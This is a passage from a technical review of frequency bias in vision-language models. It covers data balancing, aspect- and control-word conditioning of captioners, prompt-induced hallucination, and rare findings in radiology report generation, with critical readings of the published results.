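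Balancing also left a large part of the association in place. In a later trial with SigLIP and cleaner data, the researchers gave the model pictures of a man and a woman and asked which showed, for example, a nurse. For the most biased occupation, balancing reduced the difference between the two groups from 38.8 points to 29.9 on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more varied photographs. The models could still tell men from women as accurately as before.

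In the main experiments, balancing improved classification but reduced retrieval accuracy. The researchers traced both changes to the removal of pictures containing people, which are rare in ImageNet but make up more than 40% of COCO. The drop in retrieval accuracy disappeared in the SigLIP trial, where ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. That trial changed the model, the data quality and the length of training together, so it doesn't show which change prevented the drop.

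These results also help explain why balancing works at web scale, while the effect of loss weights often fades in smaller experiments. Byrd and Lipton's networks could fit every training example after many passes. CLIP models go through billions of examples only a few times, so they never fit them all, and the mix of examples still matters.

### Balancing data for a generative model

Developers of generative models have also started balancing their training data. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an open model from 2025, was trained on 85 million concept-balanced images. To measure the effect of balancing, researchers need to train the same model with and without it, as Song and colleagues did with LLaVA-1.5.

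Their method, ADR, changes only the instruction data. It starts from the researchers' counts of four kinds of entity: nouns, objects, pairs of objects and question types. An entity $e$ that occurs in $N_e$ examples gets the value

$$P_e=\frac{\tau}{N_e},$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold for its kind. To thin out the common data, the algorithm selects entities with this probability and keeps an example only if it contains enough selected entities. MetaCLIP, in contrast, requires only one. This reduced the data from 665,000 examples to 581,000.

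ADR then fills the 84,000 vacant places with synthetic examples. For a picture with a rare entity, an image generator redraws the scene in a different style with the same objects. A captioning model describes the new picture, and a language model expands the description into a conversation. In a simpler variant, a language model replaces common nouns in existing conversations with rarer synonyms.

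An example gets no synthetic copies if its highest $P_e$ is below 1, one if it is between 1 and 4, and two if it is higher. For nouns, $\tau$ is 120, so a noun that occurs in a single example has a $P_e$ of 120. That example still gets only two copies, so the noun ends up in three examples and remains extremely rare.

LLaVA-1.5's scores on eleven benchmarks rose by a relative average of 4.36%. More than a third of that average comes from SEED-Bench-2, a broad test of image understanding, where accuracy rose from 48.7% to 57.4%. But in a comparison with other methods, the same paper reports 57.2% for the original model on what appears to be the same test. With that starting score, the average gain would be about 2.8%. The method also improved a second model, ShareGPT4V, by an average of about one percentage point on the ten benchmarks scored in percent.

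Thinning alone raised some scores and lowered others. On a test of questions that require outside knowledge, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.3% with thinning alone and to 57.4% when synthetic data was added. On a university-level test, it fell from 35.3% to 34.8% with thinning alone but rose to 36.7% with synthetic data. Discarding 84,000 examples evidently did little harm, but combining thinning with synthetic data improved scores on all eleven benchmarks.

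Accuracy on rare content improved only slightly. On ScienceQA, the science benchmark where the gap between common content and the rarest fifth grew, it also grew for the rarest 5%, from 6.7 points to 8.5. Accuracy on that 5% rose from 67.9% to 70.1%, but accuracy on common content rose more. Thinning alone raised accuracy on common content by 1.6 points but did not raise it on the rarest fifth.

One possible reason is that ADR copies whole examples. A picture chosen because it contains a bollard also contains a road, a pavement and perhaps a car, so each synthetic copy adds training examples of those as well.

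The definitions of the groups also weaken the result as a test of frequency bias. Song and colleagues sorted the questions by how often their content occurs in ScienceQA itself, which may differ from how often it occurs in LLaVA's training data. The sizes of the groups are also unclear. If the tail were 20% of the questions and the head 80%, the original model's overall accuracy would be 0.2 × 68.5 + 0.8 × 74.6 = 73.4%, but the paper gives 69.3%. The scores for the original, thinned and final models would all fit a head of about 13% of the questions and a tail of about 87%. If the rarest 5% means 5% of the questions, that group has only about 100 questions, and the improvement is two more correct answers.

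Song and colleagues also argue that rare entities cause most of LLaVA's failures. They ranked its wrong answers on two benchmarks by how common the relevant entities were in the training data, and found that the rarer half of the failures covered 99.7% of all entities. But about 97% of the entities in the training data were rare to begin with, so correct answers might well cover a similar share. By the same figures, the other half of the failures involved the most common 0.3% of entities. Comparing the error rates for rare and common entities would be a better test. Song and colleagues come closer to that comparison when they report that wrong answers tended to involve rarer entities than correct answers did.

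### Repeated, new and synthetic examples

Discarding common examples adds no information about rare ones, but it helps because more of the training time goes to the rare examples and because it often removes bad captions too. It works best in collections so large that many common examples are redundant. In *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024), a CLIP model trained on half of a collection of about 3 million pairs scored 11.5% on ImageNet, and one trained on a MetaCLIP-style selection of the same size scored 12.9%. A model trained on the whole collection scored 17.4%, although it also trained for about twice as long.

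Repeating pictures of rare categories gives a model more practice with them, and DynamiCS's results suggest that this helps somewhat. However, as with class-balanced batches, the model may memorise those pictures instead of learning what the category looks like.

New pictures reduce that risk. The best evidence that they help comes from Xu and colleagues, who kept the cap at 20,000 but drew from a much larger pool of web pages. Common concepts had already reached the cap in the smaller pool, so most of the additional pairs came from rarer concepts. The table gives results for a larger CLIP model, again with 12.8 billion training examples in every run.

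| Pool and cap | Pairs | ImageNet | Birds | Flowers | Cars | Average of 26 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pool, 20,000 | 400 million | 76.2% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 84.7% | 67.1% |
| Larger pool, 20,000 | 1 billion | 79.0% | 83.1% | 84.7% | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Larger pool, 170,000 | 2.5 billion | 79.2% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 88.7% | 69.8% |

Adding pairs for rarer concepts raised accuracy on birds and flowers by 7 to 8 points without reducing it on cars. Raising the cap then added another 1.5 billion pairs, with a larger share for common concepts. Car accuracy rose again, but accuracy on birds and flowers fell by about 3 points, and the overall average hardly changed. When the amount of training is fixed, training on more pictures of cars leaves less time for other concepts.

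Synthetic examples fall between repeating existing images and adding new ones. An image generator can add information if it learned what a night snake looks like from pictures that the new training set lacks, but it may draw rare things badly. ADR avoids some of this risk by starting from a real photograph and preserving its objects, but that also means it adds little beyond a change of style.

Synthetic captions have the same limitation. Ghosh and colleagues had a vision-language model write new captions for their images, using the original caption and a list of detected objects. With random batches, the new captions raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 17.3% to 21.7%, but accuracy on the rare concepts in Let It Wag! rose only from 5.1% to 5.9%. With balanced batches, the new captions lowered accuracy on Let It Wag! from 7.5% to 7.1%.

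Rewriting the original captions looks more promising. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling* includes scores for LaCLIP, which trains on captions rewritten by a language model. LaCLIP was more accurate than a standard CLIP model trained on the same collection, by 9.3 points on Let It Wag! and 2.3 points on ImageNet. A person who photographs a night snake often knows its name, and a rewritten caption can keep that name even when no captioning model would recognise the snake.

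## Trials of conditioning on an aspect or a control word

Balancing the data gives a model more practice with rare categories but still leaves it to decide what to mention. Conditioning takes that decision away. A user or a second model supplies an aspect, such as colour, or a control word, such as "bollard", and the captioner describes the image accordingly. For an image $x$, an ordinary captioner gives a description $y$ the probability

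$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a),$$

where $a$ is the aspect that the description covers. A request for one aspect removes the factor $p(a\mid x)$, which favours aspects that people mention often, but $p(y\mid x,a)$ still depends on the training data.

### Requesting one aspect of an object

In *Prompting Vision-Language Models For Aspect-Controlled Generation of Referring Expressions*, Guo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trained a model to describe one object in a picture so that a reader can tell it from the others. They adapted BLIP, an open captioning model from 2022, and marked the object by drawing a red rectangle on the picture. The model still receives the whole scene, so it can mention neighbouring objects. The default prompt is "Describe the red box inside the image". To control the aspect, the user adds "by color", "by location", "by action" or "by shape", or a combination.

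To produce training prompts, the researchers labelled the aspects in existing human descriptions, mainly by searching for keywords such as colour names, position words and verbs. Their "shape" keywords include words for size, such as "big" and "small", so "the larger bird" counts as a description by shape. "A man in white waving a bat" counts as both colour and action.

Part of the training taught the model to tell similar objects apart. It had to judge whether a description matched the object marked with a rectangle, and in the mismatched pairs the description fit another object in the same picture. For example, "the man in the middle" might appear with the rectangle around a different man.

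The table compares how often each aspect occurs in the training descriptions with how often it appeared in the model's output when that aspect was requested. Some descriptions count toward more than one share in the second column, and about 2% had no label. The last column gives CIDEr, which measures word overlap with human references. A value of 1.0 here corresponds to 100 on the scale most captioning studies use.

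| Requested aspect | Training descriptions with it | Outputs with it on request | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 58% | 79% | 0.971 |
| Colour | 44% | 87% | 0.946 |
| Action | 18% | 49% | 0.898 |
| Shape | 7% | 5% | 0.985 |

Control was weakest for the aspects with the least training data, and it failed almost completely for shape. When asked to mention shape, the model did so in 5% of its outputs, less often than people did without being asked. Requests for shape alone may also have been rarer in training than the 7% suggests, because descriptions such as "a small silver car" also have a second label.

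Training frequency doesn't explain the whole pattern, since colour did better than location although it is less common in the training data. One possible reason is that keywords miss some descriptions of location. When asked for a child's location, the model wrote "A small child sitting at a table", which contains no obvious position word. Guo and colleagues also note that some requests have no good answer, since a chair performs no action and a zebra's shape is hard to describe. They ran every request on every test object, so the 49% and 5% include many such cases. A fairer test would count only objects that at least one person had described by the requested aspect.

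It is also unclear how much difference the requests made, because Guo and colleagues don't report how often the model mentioned each aspect under the default prompt. If each aspect's share of the training data is a reasonable substitute, a request added about 43 percentage points for colour, 31 for action, 21 for location and nothing for shape. Action had the largest relative gain, appearing nearly three times as often, so conditioning can help with a fairly rare aspect.

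### Why CIDEr is a poor judge of control

A version of the model that never received aspects in its prompts scored 1.069 on CIDEr, higher than the score for any single-aspect request. CIDEr penalises a description that covers a different aspect from the references, so the lower scores don't show that the controlled descriptions were worse. One test picture shows two cats, and the references for one of them are "Shorter cat on left side" and "A cat whose tail is hiding behind the curtain". The default output, "The cat on the left", matches the first reference quite well. The output for colour, "A black cat", matches neither, although it describes the requested aspect.

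CIDEr can even be high when the captions leave out the requested aspect. Among the single-aspect prompts, the one for shape had the highest CIDEr, although the model almost never mentioned shape. Part of the drop also comes from a mismatch between training and test prompts. The controlled model scored only 0.917 with the default prompt, which was rare in training. When the prompt named all four aspects in both training and testing, the score was 1.039.

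Human raters gave 100 of the model's descriptions an average of 4.1 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.04 for an older system. Only one of the five points was for picking out the right object, and the ratings are not broken down by aspect. A description can mention the requested aspect and still fail to identify the object, as "a black cat" does if both cats are black.

Researchers could instead train a model to choose whichever aspect helps the listener. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports that current vision-language models tend to include unnecessary information and often fail to single out the object. Its model learned from simulated listeners, whose estimated gaze showed where a description led them. Training raised how often human listeners found the right object from 75.2% to 80.0% and cut the average description from 15.4 words to 4.0. Such training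 favors aspects that help someone find the object, regardless of how common they are in captions.

### Varied descriptions as training data

Guo and colleagues also tested whether controlled descriptions are useful for training a second model that finds an object from its description. They generated about three descriptions per object in two ways. One took the three best beam search results with the default prompt, and the other used three randomly chosen aspect prompts. Beam search mostly produced near copies, such as "a white and black cat laying on a man's lap" and the same sentence with "lying". The aspect prompts gave "a black and white cat" and "a cat being held by a man".

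The table shows how often two object-finding models, MDETR and VL-T5, located the right object after training on each kind of data.

| Images | MDETR, beam search | MDETR, varied aspects | VL-T5, beam search | VL-T5, varied aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 72.68% | 76.58% | 66.56% | 67.20% |
| 6,000 | 74.65% | 77.61% | 66.50% | 66.65% |
| 12,000 | 75.23% | 76.85% | 66.64% | 67.52% |

With MDETR, varied aspects added 3.9 points over beam search at 3,000 images but only 1.6 at 12,000, possibly because a larger set of images already brings some variety. With VL-T5, the gain was below one point at every size, so the benefit depends heavily on the model that uses the data.

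These are average scores, and they don't show whether MDETR became better at understanding rare aspects. Guo and colleagues did sort MDETR's errors by aspect after training it only on synthetic descriptions. They conclude that location is the hardest, because it accounts for 44.5% of the errors. But by their own counts, location also accounts for about 46% of the aspect labels in the human training descriptions. The other shares match closely too, with colour at 37% of errors and 35% of labels, action at 13% and 14%, and shape at 6% and 6%. If the test set has a similar mix, MDETR was about equally accurate on all four aspects. (Guo and colleagues give location a lower share, 38.5%, when they discuss the errors, which would make it somewhat harder than the rest.)

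They also describe the synthetic data as almost evenly divided among the four aspects, because they drew the prompts at random. That may have balanced the prompts, but the descriptions are almost certainly unbalanced if the model mentions shape in only 5% of cases when asked to. Using conditioning to balance training data therefore requires counting how often each aspect appears in the output.

### Control words from a tagger

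A model asked for an object's type could still write "traffic light" for a bollard, because the request specifies the aspect but not the word. Zhao and colleagues instead control the words with ControlCap, a system that describes a marked region of a picture. It is meant to counter caption degeneration, the drift towards the most frequent captions.

ControlCap first extracts features from the whole picture and an enlarged crop of the region. A tagger uses these features to predict which of 4,585 words apply, including objects, attributes, actions and scenes. A language model then writes the caption from the features and the predicted words. A user or another program can also supply words. In one example, the control words are "Lamborghini" and the text on the car's number plate, which a captioner would be unlikely to produce unprompted.

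In training, the control words come from the correct caption. The researchers drop some at random so that the model also learns to write captions when given few or no control words.

They added the parts one at a time and measured mean average precision (mAP) on Visual Genome, a large set of pictures with descriptions of many regions. A caption counts as correct if its METEOR score passes a threshold, and mAP averages over several thresholds. The last column shows the results when the system also received the first noun of the correct caption.

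| Version | mAP | mAP with a noun from the correct caption |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, the starting model | 37.9 | – |
| + better region features | 42.4 | – |
| + input for control words | 42.0 | 65.1 |
| + exchange between image and word features | 42.4 | 65.8 |
| + tagger that predicts control words | 42.8 | 69.0 |

Of the 4.9 points that ControlCap gained over BLIP-2 without outside help, 4.5 came from better visual features and 0.4 from the words its tagger predicted. The tagger probably added little because it works from the same image features as the captioner and learned its words from the same captions. If the features don't distinguish a bollard from a traffic light, the tagger can't either. The system worked best when it kept only words that the tagger scored above about 0.8, which rare words may seldom reach.

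The score of 69.0 is an upper bound because the noun came from the reference caption. For the caption "a black car is parked beside the street", the system received "car". From that noun it learned which object to describe and also whether the annotator wrote "car" or "vehicle", which it could not have determined from the image. Using the annotator's noun also raises the score directly. If the reference is "a black car", replacing "a dark vehicle" with "a dark car" doubles the number of matching words. Supplying the noun in the same way raised CIDEr from 181.9 to 302.3 on Visual Genome, and from 111.4 to 168.7 on a set of referring expressions.

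The captioner usually includes a control word that fits the picture. Zhao and colleagues took control words from the labels of three other datasets, and the captions contained the requested word 87.3% of the time for ImageNet classes, 95.5% for everyday objects and 82.4% for text in street scenes. GPT-4V compared captions generated with and without the control word on 100 pictures from each dataset. It chose the controlled caption for 80 of the ImageNet pictures and the uncontrolled one for 8. For everyday objects, the split was 54 to 5, with 41 ties, perhaps because most of those words were already in the captioner's vocabulary.

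ControlCap thus uses rare words well but needs another system to find them. A specialist classifier could do this, and some radiology systems similarly add predicted diagnoses to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues don't report results by word frequency, so we don't know whether the predicted words helped more with rare objects than with common ones.

### Requesting rarer words in general

*CaptionSmiths* offers a slider for how unusual a caption's words should be, which someone who can't see the picture can use without knowing which rare object to ask about. Two more sliders control the caption's length and its share of nouns and adjectives. To measure rarity, *CaptionSmiths* gives each word the value $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of times it occurs in the training captions, and averages these values over the caption. The model learns one vector for the lowest average and one for the highest,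 and uses a weighted mix of the two for settings in between.

The rarest word in a caption largely determines this average. In a ten-word caption, a word that occurs once in the data adds 0.1, while one that occurs 100 times adds 0.001. A misspelling therefore raises the average as much as an equally rare, correctly spelled name.

Captions more often named the right bird species, dog breed or car model when the slider was set higher. The test measured only recall and didn't count wrong names, so a model that guessed a species for every bird would also score higher than one that wrote "bird".

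As with ControlCap, the overlap scores benefit from hints, because in the main comparison the researchers set the sliders to the correct caption's values. CIDEr on COCO was 104.8, compared with 95.9 for a model told only which dataset's style to imitate. *Supplementary Material for CaptionSmiths* reports that the sliders also work on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, so the method isn't limited to small models. It also shows that the model still invents details in long captions, including one in which it mistakes a brown leaf for a cat's tail.

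### Prompting general-purpose models

Users can ask a general-purpose model about a particular aspect in ordinary language, and the model needs no special training for this. Liu, Xie and colleagues measured how much this helps in *What Is a Good Caption?* (2025). They annotated nearly 11,000 images and videos, each with one fact, such as the colour of a particular object. They first checked whether a model's detailed caption included the fact, then asked the model about it directly. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024.

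| Aspect | Caption mentions it | Correct when mentioned | Correct in caption, all images | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 44.5% | 67.4% | 30.0% | 47.2% |
| Colour | 73.5% | 88.0% | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| Spatial relation | 61.6% | 90.4% | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Name of a person or character | 35.1% | 80.2% | 28.1% | 37.2% |

The models gave a larger share of correct answers on all four aspects when asked directly, so some of the omissions were selection errors. Liu and colleagues call this "know but cannot tell" and define it as the share of correctly answered questions for which the caption had omitted the fact or got it wrong. Averaged over all aspects, this share ranged from about 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 43% for an open Qwen model. These figures are a little too high because some correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

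The extra information obtained by asking is less reliable than what the model includes unprompted. GPT-4o was right about the number of objects in 67.4% of the captions that mentioned it, but in only 47.2% of its direct answers. Models seem more likely to mention a fact when they are likely to be right about it, whereas a direct question leads them to answer either way.

Some aspects remain hard to obtain even when the instruction names them. *AnyCap Project* (2025) gave models instructions such as describing only an object's position or appearance, and replaced CIDEr with a measure of control. A program counts how many of the requested facts a caption contains and divides by its length:

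$$\text{key-point density}=\frac{\text{requested facts found}}{\text{words in the caption}}\times 100.$$

GPT-4o scored 3.84 for describing particular objects, 3.25 for appearance and only 1.55 for position. Two open models also scored about 1.5 for position. The low position scores fit Kamath and colleagues' finding that captions rarely describe where things are, although position may also be harder to describe concisely.

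An add-on model then rewrote the captions, using the image, the instruction and the first draft. Its larger version raised GPT-4o's score for position to 3.48 and for particular objects to 4.89, which narrowed the gap from 2.29 to 1.41. But key-point density also rises when a caption gets shorter. Cutting a caption with two requested facts from 120 words to 40 raises its density from 1.7 to 5.0. Part of the gain may therefore come from deleting irrelevant text, which helps the reader but doesn't mean that the model describes position more often.

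Listing many aspects in one prompt can make captions worse. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a text-only model answer about 50 questions per image using only its caption. They compared a plain request for a very long, detailed caption with a prompt that listed the kinds of information the questions would cover and told the captioning model to skip any that didn't apply. The list lowered the average score in 23 of 25 categories of information, and by 10.8% on average across all 25.

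| Model | Long caption, all images | With list, all images | Long caption, documents | With list, documents | Long caption, robot scenes | With list, robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.8% | 83.2% | 90.0% | 72.4% | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 86.4% | 88.7% | 81.3% | 86.8% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 83.2% | 69.9% | 70.4% |

According to Yang and colleagues, models given the list often wrote a short phrase under each heading instead of describing what was there. Captions in this test had to cover everything at once, so the result isn't evidence against requesting a single aspect. It does suggest that a developer who wants several rare aspects should request them separately. GPT-5 and Claude made small gains on robot scenes, where captions left out the most, so a list may help when a plain prompt misses a lot.

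Selection errors remain common in these newer models. GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly when it could see the image, but accuracy was about 9 points lower when the answers had to come from its captions. None of these benchmarks groups results by how often something appears in the training data, so they measure what captions leave out, which only partly overlaps with what is rare in that data.

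### Requests for things that are not there

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a person described a white car as parked. When prompted for location, the model generated "A white car parked on the side of the road", but when prompted for action, it generated "A white car driving down the street". The model could evidently describe the car as parked, but it supplied a common action when the prompt requested one.

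*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied this kind of error under controlled conditions. The researchers selected pictures in which a model had counted the objects correctly, then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed. For example, they might ask it to describe the four waterlilies in a picture of three. Averaged over these requests, three open models with about 7 billion parameters repeated the false number 43% to 64% of the time.

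When the count was easy, with two to four objects, the models accepted the false number in about 20% to 40% of cases, but with more objects the figure approached 80% to 90%. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models accepted the false number more often when they had given their original count a lower probability, though the correlation was moderate for two models (0.37 and 0.46) and weak for the third (0.10). If the same applies to object names, false mentions will be most common for rare categories, because models recognise those least confidently.

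A few of the language model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, do most of the copying. When the researchers disabled between three and ten of these heads, acceptance of false numbers fell to between 1% and 10%, and the models gave the right number 71% to 78% of the time. Disabling the same heads also reduced the copying of false colours. The models could still repeat a true sentence about the picture on request, so it seems possible to suppress false mentions without giving up control.

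Models have the most trouble with absent objects that resemble something in the picture. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) pairs an object in each of 258 COCO pictures with an absent look-alike, such as a newspaper with a magazine, and uses four kinds of question. The averages cover ten models, five of which were also tested with step-by-step reasoning.

| Question | Example | Correct |
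|---|---|---|
| Whether a present object is there | Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
| Whether an absent look-alike is there | Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| Where an unrelated absent object is | Is the television on the left or the right? | 72.8% |
| Where an absent look-alike is | Is the magazine on the left or the right? | 43.5% |

The last two questions assume that the object exists, and the correct response is to reject that assumption. Models that could often tell that there was no magazine still described its position when the question assumed there was one. Reasoning lowered accuracy on the last kind of question from 60.9% to 40.2% in the five models tested with and without it, as they came to treat weak visual cues as evidence. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best model without reasoning, fell from 74.8% to 36.8% with it.

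These results favour asking whether a rare object is present before asking for a description of it. Even then, many reports can be false if the object is rare where the system is used. Suppose 1,000 street pictures each show a bollard or something that looks like one, and only 20 contain a real bollard. At the average rates for the first two questions, a model would correctly report a bollard in about 19 of those 20 pictures and wrongly report one in about 218 of the other 980, so only 8% of its reports would be true. Wang and colleagues chose their look-alikes to be confusing, so ordinary pictures should produce fewer false reports, but at any given error rate, the share of reports that are false rises as the object becomes rarer.

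One cause of the problem may be training only on valid requests, such as questions about objects that are present in the picture. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained on such questions with a version trained to write captions. When asked about a bicycle in a picture that contained a scooter, the question-trained models described the bicycle, while the caption-trained model pointed out that the object was a scooter. The comparison rests on a handful of published examples, not a measured rate.

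Guo and colleagues' model and ControlCap were trained on aspects and control words taken from correct descriptions of the object, so neither was trained to reject requests. Developers could add requests for absent objects and inapplicable aspects, with answers that reject them. Both the valid and the invalid requests would need to include rare categories. Otherwise the model could learn that requests for rare categories are usually invalid, and conditioning would bring back the frequency bias it was supposed to remove.

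## Rare findings in radiology report generation

Radiologists record what they have ruled out as well as what they have found, so models trained on their reports see many sentences that declare a finding absent, which are rare in ordinary captions. But this also fills much of the training text with normal statements. Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, split two large collections of chest X-ray reports into 1.5 million different statements, and about 40% of these described no abnormality. The share in actual reports is probably higher, because a stock phrase such as "heart size is normal" was counted only once, however many reports contain it.

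The abnormal findings also differ widely in frequency. *SURE-Med* (Gu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that most pathologies appear in less than 1% of images in chest X-ray collections. RadGenome-ChestCT, a collection of CT scans, has 24,128 training scans and labels for 18 findings. The most common finding, lung nodules, appears in 10,999 of these scans, and the least common, fluid around the heart, appears in 1,641.

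That ratio of 7 to 1 is a mild imbalance. In CXR-LT, a series of contests in classifying chest X-rays with long-tailed labels, a disease counts as rare if it occurs in 0.1% to 1% of cases and very rare if it occurs in fewer. Fluid around the heart occurs in 6.8% of the CT scans, so experiments on this collection test less common findings rather than rare ones.

### Fluent reports that leave findings out

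*MonteRET* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for all 18 CT findings. The table shows the scores for six of these findings, from a version of the system that writes reports without consulting earlier cases.

| Finding | Training scans | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | 10,999 | 44.5% | 25.6% | 32.5% |
| Calcified artery walls | 6,607 | 62.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
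| Enlarged lymph nodes | 5,839 | 38.1% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Enlarged heart | 2,533 | 35.8% | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| Bronchiectasis (widened airways) | 2,341 | 6.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Fluid around the heart | 1,641 | 49.4% | 2.9% | 5.4% |

Enlarged lymph nodes were present in 343 test scans, but the generated reports mentioned them in about 6. Training frequency can't be the only reason for these omissions, since an enlarged heart is less than half as common as enlarged lymph nodes in the training data and had much higher recall. Lin and colleagues suggest that calcifications are easy because they look distinctive, while bronchiectasis is both subtle and less common.

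Scores based on wording didn't reflect these omissions. When the system also consulted earlier cases, the share of present findings it mentioned rose from 15.0% to 40.6%, but its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the radiologist's report, went from 0.379 to 0.378.

The micro average also understates the problem. Without earlier cases, micro F1 was 21.9%, but the average of the 18 separate F1 scores was 15.6%.

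### Giving rare findings more weight

SURE-Med applies reweighting to whole sentences. CheXbert, a program that assigns 14 labels to a report by reading its text, identifies the findings that each sentence describes as present or uncertain. The sentence's raw weight then depends on the rarest of these findings. It is 1 if the finding occurs at least 20,000 times in the training data, 1.5 if it occurs 8,000 to 20,000 times, and 2 if it occurs less often. Gu and colleagues rescale this to

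$$w=0.1+0.9\times\frac{w_{\text{raw}}}{2},$$

which gives 0.55, 0.775 and 1. They then add the weighted loss on these sentences to the ordinary loss on the whole report:

$$L=L_{\text{ordinary}}+\gamma L_{\text{weighted}}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 2, which seems to be the value used, a word in a sentence about a rare finding counts three times as much as a word in a normal statement, and a word in a sentence about a common finding counts 2.1 times as much. The method therefore mainly emphasises abnormal findings in general, and a rare finding gets only about 1.4 times the weight of a common one.

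Adding this loss to the rest of the system raised recall from 42.5% to 51.6% and lowered precision from 54.0% to 52.7%. False alarms rose more than the small drop in precision suggests. If the scores pool all findings, the reports contained about 9 more correct mentions and 10 more false ones for every 100 findings present.

To isolate the effect of rarity, Gu and colleagues also compared their weights with a version that gave every finding the maximum weight. With the frequency-based weights, F1 more than doubled for some rare findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). It changed little or fell slightly for common findings such as an enlarged heart, so the gap between rare and common findings narrowed mostly because the rare ones improved. They don't report false-alarm rates for individual findings, and they scored the reports only with CheXbert.

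### Predicting findings before writing

In *PromptMRG*, Jin, Che and colleagues (2023) found that a plain disease classifier identified findings in MIMIC-CXR better than most report-writing models did. This suggests that many omissions in reports are errors in selecting which findings to mention. Their system first runs a classifier that labels each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The language model then receives one special token per finding before it starts writing.

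These prompts raised F1 from 37.0% to 44.4%, improving both precision and recall. The gain depended on giving the language model the classifier's decisions. When Jin and colleagues instead gave it the image features that the classifier used, F1 was 35.7%, slightly worse than with no prompt.

Jin and colleagues then improved the classifier by adding labels for four more kinds of abnormality, giving it text from 21 similar cases, and training it with a form of logit adjustment. Ordinary logit adjustment uses each category's training frequency, but some fairly common findings are also hard to recognise. They therefore replaced the frequency with the classifier's average score for each finding on validation images, updated after each pass through the data.

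The logit adjustment raised F1 on seven rare findings by about 8 points on average. Overall F1 rose by only 1.2 points, to 47.6%, because frequent findings have more influence on it, and while some of these improved, others, such as lung opacity, fell slightly. Precision fell from 51.4% to 50.1% and recall rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, so the reports probably contained somewhat more false findings. CheXbert was again the only tool used to score the reports.

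Rahman and Farias (2026), in *Diagnosis-Conditioned Spatial Gating and Decoder-Level Supervised Contrastive Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, extended PromptMRG so that the predicted findings also adjust the image features at each of 49 locations. They also trained the language model to give similar representations to reports that share a positive finding. F1 rose from 48.4% to 50.2%, and precision and recall improved. They don't report results for individual findings, and they too relied on CheXbert.

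Their design has a weakness that could matter for rare findings. In training, the language model's prompts contain the true findings, but in use they contain the classifier's predictions. Because the training prompts are always right, training does little to make the model check them against the image.

Conditioning also helps with CT reports. In *Decompose and Describe*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked five medical vision-language models about 18 findings one at a time, then had them write reports on the same scans. All five scored 7 to 25 points higher in macro F1 when answering questions than when writing reports. The table shows the model with the largest difference, HuluMed-7B, and the effect of training it to list the positive findings before writing.

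| Task | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about each finding | 33.4% | 87.2% | 46.3% |
| Write a report, original model | 52.5% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Write a report, after training on CT reports | 53.8% | 33.2% | 37.7% |
| List findings, then write | 57.4% | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| List findings and write, one body region at a time | 61.2% | 48.6% | 51.4% |

HuluMed's 87.2% recall overstates its ability to recognise findings, because it gave positive answers so often that about two-thirds of them were wrong. The results of listing findings first are stronger evidence of selection errors, because listing raised recall without lowering precision. Compared with ordinary training on reports, it improved macro F1 by 5 to 13 points in all five models and improved precision in four.

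Wang and colleagues don't report separate scores for the less common findings. An automatic labeller judged all the reports. The 18 chest categories are the same as in Lin and colleagues' trial and are mostly common findings, so the test shows little about how well medical models recognise rare diagnoses.

### Whether the classifier has the same bias

In another model that Wang and colleagues trained, the list contained 48.1% of the findings present and the finished report mentioned 47.3%. Almost all of its omissions therefore arose before the model started writing. *Graph-Augmented Topological Internalization with Dual-Stream Classifiers for Medical Report Generation* (2026) likewise identifies producing accurate prompts from imbalanced data as a critical bottleneck.

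The CXR-LT contest shows that specialist classifiers still do worse on rare findings. In the 2026 edition, teams trained their models on 142,928 chest X-rays with labels taken from reports (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*). The main test covered 30 categories and used 1,400 images labelled by radiologists. The best system had a mean average precision of 58.5%, with every category weighted equally. Most of the leading teams used reweighted losses, class-balanced sampling or both, yet all the teams did worse as diseases became rarer. Dong and colleagues conclude that reweighting and resampling are not enough.

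Part of that decline comes from the measure. If a classifier ranked images at random, its average precision would be about 10% for a finding in one image out of ten, but only 0.1% for a finding in one out of a thousand. Scores for the rarest findings are also noisy, because a finding in 0.1% of images would appear only once or twice in 1,400. Since the contest compares complete systems, it can't show how large the gap would have been without reweighting or balanced sampling.

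A classifier can also rank images well but rarely report a finding, as the CLEVR-Radiology example showed. The development leaderboard in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) shows signs of this. The second-placed and ninth-placed entries ranked images about equally well, with mean average precisions of 53.5% and 51.8%, but the second-placed entry made much worse yes-or-no decisions, with a macro F1 of 20.3% compared with 36.9%.

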